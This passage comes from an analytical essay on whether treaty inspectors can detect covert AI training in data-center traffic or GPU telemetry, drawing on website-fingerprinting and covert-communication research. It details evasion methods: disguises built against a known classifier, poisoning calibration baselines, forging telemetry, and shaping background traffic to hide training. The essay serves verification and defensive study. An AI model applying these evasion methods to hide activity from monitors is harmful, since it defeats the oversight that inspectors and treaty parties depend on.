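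| Six months | 67% | 86% |

Most of the classifier's errors were missed visits rather than false alarms. In a data center, most could be false alarms, because all the innocent traffic comes from one operator's services, whereas on the web it comes from so many sites that a change at one has little effect. If the operator launches a video generator, or a model too large for one node, its innocent traffic could rise within days to levels that only AI training runs reached in the data used to build the classifier.

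Regular retraining helps. When Deng and colleagues gave each classifier ten new examples per site, Robust Fingerprinting reached 81% accuracy nine months after its original training and 70% after sixteen. *Enhancing Website Fingerprinting Attacks against Traffic Drift* (Deng, 2026) presents a system that adapts to new traffic without labels.

Updating a classifier with unchecked traffic is convenient for a web observer but risky for an inspector. If the operator introduced a training run gradually, a classifier that uses each month's traffic as its new baseline could come to classify the run as normal. An inspector should update the classifier only with traffic that somebody has checked.

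### Who supplies the honest examples?

A web observer needs training recordings of both the monitored pages and other traffic, and Shadbeh and colleagues measured how much of each is useful. About 70 recordings of each monitored page were enough to detect 90% of visits, and increasing the number to 200 added only four percentage points. Adding examples of other traffic continued to help at much larger numbers. With detection held at 90%, increasing these examples from 2,000 to 20,000 cut the false positive rate from about 0.8% to 0.2%.

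The web observer can visit the monitored pages itself, without anyone's help, and can record other people's traffic and assume that almost none of it comes from those pages. Shadbeh and colleagues made that assumption safe by choosing obscure pages to monitor. They estimate that a random visit had at most a 1-in-10,000 chance of landing on any of them.

An inspector's position is less favorable. It can produce examples of training on its own hardware, and may not need many. But it needs many examples of honest serving, recorded on the operator's machines with real customers. It cannot assume that those recordings show only honest serving, because that is what it is there to find out. If the operator is already training in secret, the classifier will learn to treat secret training as normal.

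Something like this may have happened by accident in the Tor experiment. Six of the 103 monitored pages never reached 75% detection, even with 200 examples each. Shadbeh and colleagues suspect that some real users had visited those pages, so the same traffic was in the training data under both labels. In an inspection, the same problem could affect the only activity that matters.

### Calibration runs

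The obvious remedy is a supervised calibration run. The inspector would confirm which software and models are on a group of machines, choose the jobs, and record the traffic while the machines run them. The jobs might include serving at different levels of demand, loading a new model, and training at several sizes. Like the exit-relay method of Cherubin and colleagues, a calibration run produces labelled examples from the system under observation, but the two methods differ in who controls the examples.

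| | Exit-relay recordings | Supervised calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| Where the traffic comes from | Tor users going about their business | Jobs the inspector has chosen |
| Where the label comes from | The domain name, which the relay has to look up | The inspector's own check of what is running |
| Whether the observed party can shape the examples | Hardly, since users don't know which relay is recording | Yes, since the operator knows when the test is taking place |
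| How common each activity is | As common as in real use | As common as the inspector makes it |
| Main weakness | Coarse labels, and few examples of rare sites | Short tests that may not resemble ordinary work |

Calibration runs would show what particular jobs look like on the facility's equipment and software at that time, and whether a classifier from another site works there. The inspector could also train smaller and smaller models alongside normal serving to find the smallest detectable training run. That would be more useful than a single accuracy figure, because the treaty's members could compare it with the smallest run they want to prohibit.

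The test runs would not establish that the facility's everyday traffic is what the operator claims, before or after the test. They also would not show what training looks like when the operator is trying to hide it, because a supervised operator has no reason to reveal its best way of hiding it. The operator might distort the serving examples by running unusually bulky jobs during the test. The inspector would then set a looser threshold, which would make prohibited work easier to hide later.

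Another weakness is that an inspector who tests the machines with a stream of standard requests creates artificial demand, as the scripted browsers did. Song and colleagues offer a partial solution, since AI agents that play different kinds of customers should produce more realistic demand. In the web experiment, agents also cost less than people, at about $10 per gigabyte of traffic compared with $35. But the researchers needed recordings of people to check that the agents were realistic, so the inspector would still need some real customer traffic.

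The inspector could get such traffic without taking the operator's word for it. If the treaty provides for stored data and recomputation, the inspector could rerun a random sample of declared jobs and use the traffic from those that pass as labelled examples of serving. This comes closest to the exit relay, because the traffic is real and the label doesn't depend on the operator's description. The inspector could also open ordinary customer accounts, send requests at known times and look for them in the recordings. This would provide real examples of serving but prove nothing about the rest of the traffic.

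A bandwidth cap depends less on examples than a classifier does, because the inspector can calculate it. The inspector would then use calibration runs mainly to check that honest serving fits under the cap.

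## Who adapts last, the operator or the inspector?

Classifiers do much better against disguises that were in their training data than against new ones, so an accuracy figure means little unless we know which side adapted last. Accuracy measured after the inspector has seen the operator's disguise and retrained shows how well the inspector can catch up. If the operator instead designed the disguise after studying the classifier, the figure shows how much the operator can hide until the inspector retrains.

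Fingerprinting researchers usually let the observer adapt last, by training the classifier on traffic that the defense has already padded. Recent work still does this. In *SCSM* (2026), which presents a new classifier for Tor traffic, the observer knows which defense the user has and can collect some labelled traces padded by that defense.

In research on image classifiers, the other side adapts last. An attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and the researchers try to protect the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defense is completely specified. If the defender then changes anything, the attacker gets another turn. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that tests against an attacker who doesn't know about the defense are interesting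 only "as a sanity check".

The operator is trying to fool the inspector's classifier, just as an adversary tries to fool the image classifier. The figures in fingerprinting papers therefore overstate the accuracy an inspector could expect, unless the inspector can also adapt last.

### A defense that passed its first tests

WTF-PAD, a light padding scheme designed for Tor, shows how much it matters who adapts last. In 2016, Juarez and colleagues tested it against four existing attacks. The most successful identified 26% of padded page loads among 100 home pages. Tor's developers were seriously considering this kind of padding at the time.

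Two years later, *Deep Fingerprinting* (Sirinam and Juarez, 2018) presented a neural network that identified which of 95 sites a user was visiting for 91% of page loads padded with WTF-PAD. Three of WTF-PAD's five designers, including Juarez, worked on the network. In an open-world test, the network detected 68% of visits to monitored sites with a precision of 96%, although about a third of the test visits were to monitored sites, far more than an observer would normally see.

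The new test used 1,000 recordings of each site, compared with 40 of each page in 2016, and this helped some older classifiers. One that had scored 30% against similar padding in an earlier study now scored 69%. But the attack that WTF-PAD's designers had treated as the best available still scored only 16%, so extra data alone doesn't explain why WTF-PAD failed. Sirinam and Juarez think the network succeeded because it can find distinctive patterns anywhere in a trace. WTF-PAD disrupted some of these patterns at random and left others almost intact.

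The table shows how three defenses performed in successive closed-world tests. Each figure is the accuracy of the best attack. The last column comes from Khajavi and Wang's comparison of published results. The tests used different recordings and settings, so small differences between figures mean little.

| Defense | 2016 | 2018 | Strongest published attack by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTF-PAD | 26% | 91% | 97% |
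| Walkie-Talkie | Not tested | 50% | 94% |
| Tamaraw | 19% | 17% | 25% |

### What a guarantee covers

WTF-PAD is an empirical defense, so the only evidence for it was that the attacks people had tried had failed. Tamaraw is a provable defense, with a calculated ceiling on the accuracy of any attack. Khajavi and Wang compared five defenses without such a ceiling, and the best attack scored at least 67% against four of them. The fifth, Palette, held the best attack to 36% by making groups of similar sites look alike, but it protects only the sites it was built around.

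To calculate a ceiling, Khajavi and Wang count how many original traces would have produced the padded trace that the observer sees. Suppose N original traces all lead to the same padded trace, and the page that accounts for most of them contributes M. The observer's best strategy is to guess that page, which is correct with probability

M / N

If 20 original traces become the same padded trace and the most common page accounts for 5 of them, an attacker's best guess is right 25% of the time. Averaging this over all padded traces gives the highest accuracy any attacker can reach against the defense.

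Bounds also help designers judge a defense before anyone attacks it. *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson, 2014) compared a variant of BuFLO with the best possible trade-off between protection and bandwidth. The variant came six times closer to that limit than ordinary Tor traffic did, but its overhead was high.

A defense's guarantee covers only the measurements it takes into account. The Walkie-Talkie defense makes pairs of sites look alike, and its designers calculated that an observer who used the main features of existing attacks could be right at most half the time. The Deep Fingerprinting attack came close to that limit, at 49.7%. Its two best guesses included the correct site 98% of the time, so an observer who knew which languages the user could read might often have picked the right one. Later attacks also used packet timing, and one reached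 97%, according to the review by Mathews and colleagues. An operator could likewise match serving on every measurement the inspector is known to take and still be detected through another.

A user can also try to regain the last move by constantly changing the padding. *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses* describes a program that generates many padding schemes and uses a different one for each connection, so that an observer can't train on the exact scheme in use. A VPN company has run it for a year with thousands of daily users. An observer who has the same program can still train on other schemes it generates. An operator would keep its program secret, so an inspector probably could not do this.

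### Five rounds of disguised AI training

Nobody seems to have run a contest like this on traffic inside a data center. The closest evidence is *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, in which Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia played both operator and inspector over five rounds. They used telemetry, not network traffic. Once a second, they collected nine readings that NVIDIA chips report about themselves, such as power draw, temperature and memory use.

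The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine models of chip, about 117 chip-hours in total. Of the runs, 867 were training, and 421 of those were disguised. The rest were inference and non-AI work, such as scientific computing. Overall, the classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training 98.2% of the time, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. These figures mostly reflect cases where the inspector adapts last, because the classifier had usually been trained on other runs with the same disguise.

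The results by round are more informative. In each round, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises aimed at the current classifier's weaknesses, then retrained the classifier. In round 5, they designed the disguises with full knowledge of how the classifier worked. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier detected, from the most successful disguise to the least.

| Round | Before retraining | After retraining on other disguises only | After retraining on the same disguise |
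|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% | 100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% | 100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% | 100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% | 100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 6–100% | 43–87% | 100% |

The low end of each range matters most, since an operator needs only one disguise that works. Before retraining, when the operator had adapted last, at least one disguise kept detection below 50% in four of the five rounds. After retraining on the same disguise, detection was perfect, but only because the researchers had written the disguises and could train on fully labeled examples, which a real operator would not hand over.

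The middle column is closest to the position of an inspector who expects to be deceived but doesn't know how. Its lowest figure rose from 59% to 98% over four rounds, then fell to 43% once the disguises were designed around how the classifier works. The average across all 20 types of disguise was 92%.

Gargiulo and Kulp found something similar when they measured power with an external probe. Their classifier detected the hardest disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the AI model, when its training data did not include that disguise. Detection rose to at least 98% after they added a rule that checked for a sign of AI training that the disguise had failed to hide. But they wrote the rule after seeing the disguise, and did not test it against an operator who knew about it.

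### Are defenders "structurally favored"?

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", mainly for a physical reason. Training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because the backward part of training takes about twice as much computation as the forward part. An operator can spread this energy out or train less, but cannot avoid using it. They also found that disguises spread over several chips were the easiest to catch, at 99.6% or better even when the classifier had not seen them.

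Other measurements support the idea that hiding training has drawbacks. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%. Rahman and Tajdari also put a power meter between a desktop computer and the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than its AI chip's power reading. Under four of the disguises, the difference was 180 to 230 watts, because the main processor was helping to hide the training. These disguises altered the chip's readings but made the computer's total power draw more suspicious.

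A disguise that uses a lot of extra energy can still succeed, and the operator may be able to attribute that energy to permitted work. The results for several chips are also tentative, because those disguises all date from round 4, before the researchers let the evading side study the classifier, and the largest machine had only eight chips.

The same two people also wrote both the disguises and the classifier. This may have helped evasion, because they knew the classifier well when they wrote the disguises. It may also have helped detection, because disguises written by the same people are likely to resemble one another, which makes an unseen one easier to catch. A state could put many more people on the problem for years, and one pod of 128 chips could match the computing time of the whole experiment in less than an hour.

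An outside test was less favorable to the defender. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, ran Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on new recordings. The original version completely missed one disguised training run. The version retrained on known disguises caught the run, but it also labelled as training every recording of a model reading customers' prompts, which was ordinary work it hadn't seen before.

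Rahman and Tajdari call round 5 a "disaster scenario", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. Under a treaty, this scenario might be normal, since the operator's own government could help negotiate the checks. Rahman and Tajdari leave open whether an evader with this knowledge can always win.

Finally, the whole contest assumes that the operator can't falsify the readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that on today's chips, somebody with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress them. An operator who can replay readings from permitted work doesn't need to disguise prohibited work, and retraining the classifier won't help the inspector. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and say that their method needs tamper-resistant hardware. An inspector's own power probe or network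 tap would avoid this problem.

These results support the claim that hiding takes substantial resources and that an inspector can catch up quickly once it has examples of the disguise. They do not show that the defender is ahead at any given moment.

### Learning only the declared work

An inspector may not have to keep up with an operator's disguises. Kimpson fitted a detector only to recordings of the work an operator had declared, so that it would flag anything else. To hide training, the operator then has to imitate a particular declared job, which is harder than not looking like training.

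The experiment used one chip, a small language model and 23.4 hours of recordings from an external current probe. The detector had never seen an example of training, but it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training under five types of disguise. It also caught all 188 short periods of training hidden among declared work on the test day, usually within about three seconds.

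This method moves the contest earlier, to when the inspector records the declared work. In one test, Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed every hidden run of one kind and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector. An operator could therefore defeat the detector before monitoring begins, and Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings.

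None of the disguises had been adapted to this detector, and the best-hidden run scored only slightly above the alarm threshold. A real site would also have to declare far more kinds of work than the experiment covered.

### Who moves last under a treaty

Researchers choose who adapts last in an experiment, but in an inspection that depends on the agreed procedures. The host state will probably insist on examining the inspector's equipment before it is installed. If the classifier runs on that equipment, the operator can study it and design a disguise to match. If every software update also has to be examined, the operator will always be able to adapt last.

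The inspector could avoid this by installing equipment that only records, and analyzing the recordings elsewhere. The host would know what the inspector measures but not how it interprets the measurements, and the inspector could retrain its classifier at any time. In Rahman and Tajdari's contest between classifiers and disguises, detection of the best-hidden unseen disguise fell from 98% in round 4 to 43% in round 5. That suggests secrecy is valuable, although the two rounds used different disguises. The secrecy would weaken over time, because whenever the inspector questions a run, the operator learns something about what gave it away.

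An inspector that keeps the recordings can adapt last, even against an operator who knows today's methods, because the operator can't change the record of a past run. A Tor user who relied on WTF-PAD in 2016 was fairly safe from the classifiers of the time, but anyone who had saved the traffic could have tried again with Deep Fingerprinting in 2018. An operator would likewise have to fool every classifier that anyone invents while the records exist.

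Verification researchers have written little about who adapts last. Kimpson and colleagues mention chips that log their activity for later analysis, but only as one of several monitoring options. The rest of this argument is inference.

Later analysis can use only what the inspector decided to keep. The attacks that broke Walkie-Talkie needed packet timing, so they would not have worked on traffic totals for every 15 seconds, like those in the four-chip test of bandwidth caps. For text serving, a year of packet records from a 72-chip node would fit on an ordinary disk. By the earlier estimate, the node sends about 1.44 million bytes a second, so storing 16 bytes about the time, size and direction of each 1,500-byte packet would take up about half a terabyte a year.

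If the operator stores the records, the inspector could use commitments to detect any change to them, but not to recover anything the operator had deleted. The treaty would therefore also have to set a minimum time for the operator to keep the records.

The inspector may also get the examples it lacked later on. A former employee could reveal the disguise years afterward, or an investigation could uncover the software. The inspector could then run the disguise on its own machines, record the results and retrain its detector. This would move it from the middle column of the table of rounds to the last, where even the round 5 disguises were detected every time.

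Reanalysis can't help, though, if a disguise makes the records of training and serving identical, as Tamaraw does for web pages that it pads to the same length. No future classifier could separate them. Training that never crosses a monitored cable also leaves no record to reanalyze.

### What late detection can and cannot do

The prospect of later analysis makes cheating riskier. Suppose that monitoring has a 50% chance of exposing a prohibited run while it is under way, and that reanalysis has an 80% chance of exposing a run that got through. The operator's total risk of exposure is then

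1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 90%

With these illustrative numbers, the records could greatly increase the operator's risk even though half of all prohibited runs would still finish undetected.

The risk of being caught years later should deter operators that will still have something to lose, such as a company that wants to stay in business or a state that benefits from the treaty. It might also deter engineers, if they could face prosecution long after the project ended. This fits Shavit's covert adversary, which will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. The risk would have much less effect on leaders who expect to be out of office by then, or on a government that believes the new model will give it a decisive lead before anyone finds out.

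Detecting a training run late cannot undo it. A finished model is a set of files that the operator can copy and hide, so even a state that agreed to destroy it would struggle to prove that no copies remained. By the time inspectors detected the training, the model might have helped to build its successors or found military uses, and the states that complied would have lost time. Researchers took two years to break WTF-PAD, while a large training run may take only a few months.

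How serious a late discovery is depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty limits how much computing each state may use for training in a year, the parties could respond by cutting the cheater's future allowance. If it is meant to prevent a dangerous model from ever existing, it needs a measure that works during the training run, such as a bandwidth cap.

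## Rare violations, long observation and the cost of errors

An inspector who detects 99% of training and wrongly flags 3% of honest work can still be wrong about almost every alarm, because nearly all the work they check will be honest. But a large training run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can test the same machines many times before deciding. How much this helps depends on whether the same errors recur across tests and on who controls the traffic that hides the run.

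### When most alarms are false

Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *Effective Attacks and Provable Defenses for Website Fingerprinting*, built a classifier that identified 85% of visits to 100 monitored pages and wrongly flagged 0.6% of other visits. Suppose one visit in 1,000 is to a monitored page. Out of 100,000 visits, 100 are to monitored pages, and the classifier catches 85 of them. It also flags about 599 of the other 99,900 visits, so only 85 of its 684 alarms, or about 12%, are correct.

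Better detection would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. If a classifier caught all 100 sensitive visits but made the same number of false alarms, 14% of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. The best earlier attack had a true positive rate of 83% but a false positive rate of 6%, so at the same base rate only 1.4% of its alarms would be correct.

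In *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, Wang (2018) argued that observers should give up some detections to get alarms they can act on. In the hardest test, only about one in 1,000 of the user's visits was to a sensitive page. The best existing attack had a precision of 1.4% in this test, and rejecting low-confidence matches raised precision to 78%. Wang was willing to detect as few as 20% of sensitive visits because people return to the same pages, which gives the observer another chance.

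No comparable figures exist for traffic inside data centers, so the treaty calculations here are illustrations that use rates from *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. The classifier in that paper, which used 30-second windows of chip readings, detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. If a traffic test had the same rates and the inspector ran it once a day on each of 1,000 honest pods, it would produce about 31 false flags a day. If one more pod were training, the test would almost certainly flag it, but only about 3% of that day's flags would be correct. Applying the test to every 30-second window would produce about 88 false flags a day for each honest pod.

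Nobody knows the base rate of cheating, and a treaty that works will lower it. If inspections deter every operator, every alarm will be false.

A large training run is easier to find than a single cheating pod because it needs many pods at once. On an ordinary day, 1,000 honest pods would usually produce between 20 and 42 false flags. If 100 of the pods were training under a disguise that the test caught only 43% of the time, the total number of flags would rise to about 70. The inspector could see that something had changed without knowing which pods were responsible. But an honest operator who launched a new service on 100 pods could cause the same jump.

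### Repeating the test

The simplest way to use a long observation is to wait for several flags. Suppose the inspector acts only if the test flags a pod on at least five days out of ten. If errors on different days are independent, the chance that this happens to an honest pod is

C(10,5) × 0.0306⁵ × 0.9694⁵ + … ≈ 0.000006

Here C(10,5) is the number of ways to choose five days out of ten, and the dots stand for the much smaller chances of six or more flags. At six in a million, 1,000 pods judged every ten days would produce one false alarm every four or five years.

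The rule would still catch most training that the test can detect. A disguised run that the test flags on 43% of days has a 44% chance of triggering the rule in any ten-day period and a 99.5% chance over 90 days. But in the last round of Rahman and Tajdari's contest before they retrained the classifier, one disguise cut daily detection to 6%. A run with that detection rate would have only about a 0.1% chance of triggering the rule over 90 days.

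Web observers benefit from repetition too. *The One-Page Setting* describes an observer who watches 1,000 users to find the 30 who visit a particular page. Visits to that page make up 3% of those 30 users' page loads. The users have Tamaraw padding, and the classifier catches 90% of visits to the page but also flags 20% of other visits. After 100 page loads per user, the observer correctly identifies only 7% of the 30. This rises to 34% after 1,000 page loads and over 98% beyond 10,000, even though the false positive rate is more than 200 times the overall base rate.

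The observer found a smaller share of the visitors when the sensitive visits were spread across more people. With Decoy padding and 2,000 page loads per user, it found over 98% of the visitors when fewer than 20 people made all 1,800 sensitive visits, but 35% when 100 people made 18 visits each. An operator who moved a training job from pod to pod could similarly keep any one pod from collecting many flags, although the total for the site would still rise.

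All these calculations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful in a data center. An honest pod that runs an unusual workload, such as a scientific simulation, may trigger a false alarm every day for as long as the workload lasts. The Tor Project raised the same objection about innocent web pages that resemble monitored ones. The table shows how much the results depend on this assumption, using the same 1,000 honest pods and 3.06% error rate.

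| Where the false flags come from | False flags a day | Honest pods flagged on at least five days in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, spread evenly over all pods | 31 | 0.006 |
| 99% random errors, 1% from pods with unusual work | 31 | 0.3 |
| Only from pods with unusual work | 31 | 31 |

Every row has the same daily count, so an inspector could not distinguish these cases by their average error rate alone. If one false flag in a hundred comes from a pod that always fails, the five-day rule produces about 50 times as many false alarms as a calculation that assumes independent errors predicts. Before relying on such a rule, the inspector should check whether the same pods are falsely flagged repeatedly.

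Misses can repeat in the same way. If the test misses 1.1% of training because of random noise, repeated tests will soon catch any run. But if it misses that 1.1% because one kind of disguise always works, an operator who finds that disguise can use it every day, and ninety tests will be no more likely to catch the run than one.

### How fast evidence accumulates

Counting flags throws information away, because a reading just below the alarm threshold is treated like any other pass. An inspector who knew exactly how often honest and cheating pods produce each possible reading could add up the evidence from all of them. The Chernoff–Stein lemma, a standard result in statistics, gives the best rate at which such an inspector can reduce misses. If the false-alarm rate is fixed and the inspector makes n independent observations, the chance of a miss falls roughly as

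exp(−nD)

D measures how far honest and cheating traffic differ in a single observation. It is known as the relative entropy, and Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2013), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, write it as

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where P(x) is the probability that an honest pod produces reading x, Q(x) is the probability that a cheating pod does, and the sum covers all possible readings.

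Even a tiny D adds up over a long observation. Suppose D is 0.0001 per minute. If the readings followed a bell curve, a cheater would produce that value by raising average traffic by only 1.4% of its standard deviation. Nobody could see such a change in an hour of data. But 90 days contain 129,600 minutes, so nD is about 13 and the formula gives a miss probability of about two in a million.

That figure is too optimistic as a forecast. The lemma describes how quickly misses fall in the long run, and 90 days is not long when D is so small. For bell-curve readings, it is possible to calculate the chance of a miss directly:

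| Length of observation | exp(−nD) | Actual chance of a miss, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3% | 27% |
| 90 days | 2 in a million | 0.3% |
| 180 days | 1 in 180 billion | 1 in 2 million |

A miss rate of 0.3% would still be excellent, but to achieve it the inspector would wrongly accuse ten of 1,000 honest pods. If the inspector allowed only one false alarm per million pods, it would miss the cheater 37% of the time after 90 days. The long-run formula does not show this trade-off.

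Successive minutes of traffic are also not independent, because a pod often does similar work for hours. If 60 consecutive readings provided no more information than one, 90 days would supply only 2,160 useful observations, and the formula would give a miss probability of 81% instead of two in a million. *A doubly composite Chernoff-Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) proves a version of the lemma that allows correlated observations, so the miss probability can still fall exponentially despite correlation. But the inspector generally has to calculate the rate of that fall from long sequences of readings, because comparing single readings can give the wrong rate.

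An inspector would have to tell many honest patterns from many cheating patterns, because a treaty permits many kinds of work and an operator can cheat in many ways. Brandão and colleagues show that the rate then depends on the honest and cheating patterns that are hardest to tell apart. Every new service the treaty permits can bring the two sets of patterns closer together.

Under their result, letting the adversary choose a new pattern for each observation, after seeing all the earlier ones, does not slow the inspector down in the long run. But the result requires each set of patterns to include every random mixture of its members. Brandão and colleagues explain why with coins. An inspector can easily learn to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads a third of the time, or from one that lands heads two-thirds of the time. But a cheater who picks one of the two biased coins at random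 before each toss produces the same distribution of results as a fair coin. In a data center, an operator might switch between two suspicious traffic patterns whose mixture looks honest. An inspector who had tested each pattern separately would wrongly conclude that it could detect both.

If an operator can match honest traffic exactly, D is zero and the chance of a miss stays the same however long the inspector watches. The inspector also has to know P, and its estimate of P will be wrong if the recordings it treats as honest include traffic from secret training.

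### The square-root law

Information theorists have worked out how much someone can hide from a watcher who accumulates evidence over time, a problem they call covert communication. A sender tries to reach a receiver by radio while a warden, who knows the sender's methods but not a secret that the sender and receiver share, tries to detect whether any transmission is taking place. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* that the sender can hide an amount of data proportional to the square root of the time available. A sender who persistently exceeds that limit will either be caught or send a message that the receiver cannot decode reliably.

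*Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) gives an intuitive explanation in which a warden adds up the radio power it receives over n readings. The total from background noise grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only with √n. To stay hidden, a signal's total power over those readings has to fit within that variation.

Relative entropy leads to the same answer. For a weak signal of power p in noise of power σ², the 2012 proof uses the approximation

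D ≈ p² / (4σ⁴)

Halving the signal per observation, p, divides the warden's evidence per observation, D, by four, so the warden needs four times as long to collect the same evidence. To keep the total evidence nD constant as the number of observations n grows, the sender has to reduce p in proportion to 1/√n. The total signal, n × p, still grows with √n.

If a similar limit applies to treaty inspection, longer observation helps the inspector. Suppose an operator could safely hide 10 GB in one day. Over 90 days it could hide 900 GB at a constant rate, but only about 95 GB under the square-root law, which is about 7% of one full set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1.

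Web users face nearly the same limit. *The One-Page Setting* calculates how many times somebody with Tamaraw padding can visit a monitored page before an observer is at least 90% likely to identify them, with less than a 1% chance of wrongly identifying somebody who never visits it:

| Page loads observed | Visits to the monitored page | Share of all visits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 55% |
| 50 | 16 | 32% |
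| 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 7% |

The number of visits stays close to 2.2 times the square root of the number of page loads. The noise comes from false alarms, and their random variation also grows with that square root.

### When the operator controls the background

The square-root law holds because the sender cannot change the noise, but a data center operator can because it produces most of the traffic around a hidden training run. None of the work on covert communication discussed here covers data centers, so the comparisons below are inference.

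Later research considered a warden who is unsure how much noise to expect. An early result suggested that this uncertainty would let the sender hide data at a constant rate, but other researchers pointed out that the warden could measure the noise during quiet periods, which restored the square-root law. *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) recounts this history and adds a jammer, a transmitter that varies its power at random from one period to the next. The warden could then no longer use quiet periods to predict later noise, so the sender could again hide data at a constant rate, even from the best possible detector.

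The jammer in that proof does not know when the sender is transmitting. If the two cooperate, hiding becomes easy. The jammer turns its noise down when the sender starts and back up when the sender stops, so the warden sees no change.

| Background | Hidden data over time | Closest case in a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, and the warden knows its level | Grows with the square root of time | Stable serving with a checked baseline |
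| Steady, but the warden has to measure it | Still the square root | A calibration run that remains valid afterward |
| Varies unpredictably | Can grow in proportion to time | Customer demand that swings from day to day |
| Adjusted to hide the signal | Grows in proportion to time | An operator that cuts other traffic whenever training traffic flows |

A calibration run would therefore help only if the background stayed comparable afterward, and an operator could prevent that. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) shows that a sender who benefits from the warden's uncertainty can hide data at a constant rate with a low risk of detection, but that this rate falls toward zero as the acceptable risk does. This matters for deterrence because an operator determined not to be caught gains much less from a varying background than one willing to accept some risk.

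An operator who controls the background traffic can also replace some of it, whereas a radio sender can only add to the background. Bash and colleagues (2015) draw this distinction when they compare radio with steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary files. Someone with a complete statistical model of the ordinary files can hide data in them at a constant rate, because the altered files still fit the model.

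However, replacement can hide only as much traffic as the background contained. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-chip node serving text moves about 11 TB in 90 days. Even if the operator replaced every byte, the node could send DeepSeek-R1's full gradients only about eight times, once for each step of ordinary pretraining. The loss of the square-root law is therefore most serious for low-communication training and reinforcement learning, and for sites that can claim heavy background traffic from images or video.

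An inspector can also reduce the background it must treat as noise. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, study a warden who knows about the public transmissions on a channel and subtracts as much of them as possible. The square-root law then applies to the remainder, and the amount of data that can be hidden is proportional to the remainder's variance. In a data center, the inspector could use commitments and recomputation to do this subtraction. If the inspector could match traffic to declared jobs well enough to remove 99% of the variance, the operator could hide only a hundredth as much data.

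The proof covers only wardens who know how the remainder normally behaves. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases where the sender uses features of the public traffic that the warden cannot track, and they note that constant-rate hiding may be possible if the sender can choose what counts as normal behavior. They also find that a sender does best by putting more of the hidden signal where the remainder varies most, so the inspector should concentrate its checks on the traffic it can explain least well.

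### What an error costs

Whether 12% precision is good enough depends on what the observer does next. *The One-Page Setting* suggests that an observer could use fingerprinting to choose targets for phone taps or other surveillance that is too expensive to apply to everyone. At 12% precision, about one in eight investigations would find a real visit, which may be acceptable if the observer loses only some time on the other seven.

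A treaty party has more to lose from either kind of error. A false accusation makes it harder to get support for the next one, and a long series of false alarms gives a real cheater an excuse.

A simple rule connects these costs to the evidence. Acting on a suspicion makes sense when the probability of a violation exceeds

F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of acting against an innocent party and M is the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. If the two are equal, the inspector should act above 50%. If F is only a ninth of M, it should act above 10%. F is small for a request to rerun some stored work and very large for a public accusation, so the same evidence can justify one and not the other.

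Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to accept more false positives than a cloud company would, because the company does not want to flag its own customers. That tolerance makes sense if the regulator's alarms lead to another check, but it would be dangerous for a treaty body that sent its alarms straight to member governments.

Follow-up checks can make a poor first test useful. On the day with 31 false flags and one real one, the inspector could rerun stored work from every flagged pod. If this check cleared 99% of the honest pods and caught 95% of the cheating ones, the share of correct alarms would rise from 3% to about 75%. A visit could then settle the remaining cases. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technical methods that do not exist yet. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers on-site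 inspections more reliable than remote monitoring, though inspections depend on the host's consent.

The acceptable false positive rate then depends largely on how many follow-up checks the inspector can make. An inspector might manage 31 automated reruns a day, but not 31 visits. With only two visits a week to a site with 1,000 pods, the inspector would need a false positive rate of about 0.03% a day, roughly a hundredth of the rate in the example. The inspector could get closer to that rate by acting only on high-confidence flags, as Wang proposed for the web. This stricter test would miss training pods more often, but a long run gives the inspector many chances to detect them. Even if the test flagged a training pod on only one day in ten, the probability of flagging it at least once in 90 days would be 99.99%, again provided that the misses are independent.

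Follow-up also deals with the repeated false alarms that longer observation cannot remove. After confirming that a strange workload is a weather simulation, for example, the inspector can add it to the baseline and stop flagging it. Repeated misses are harder, because the inspector has no reason to follow up on a disguised workload that is never flagged.

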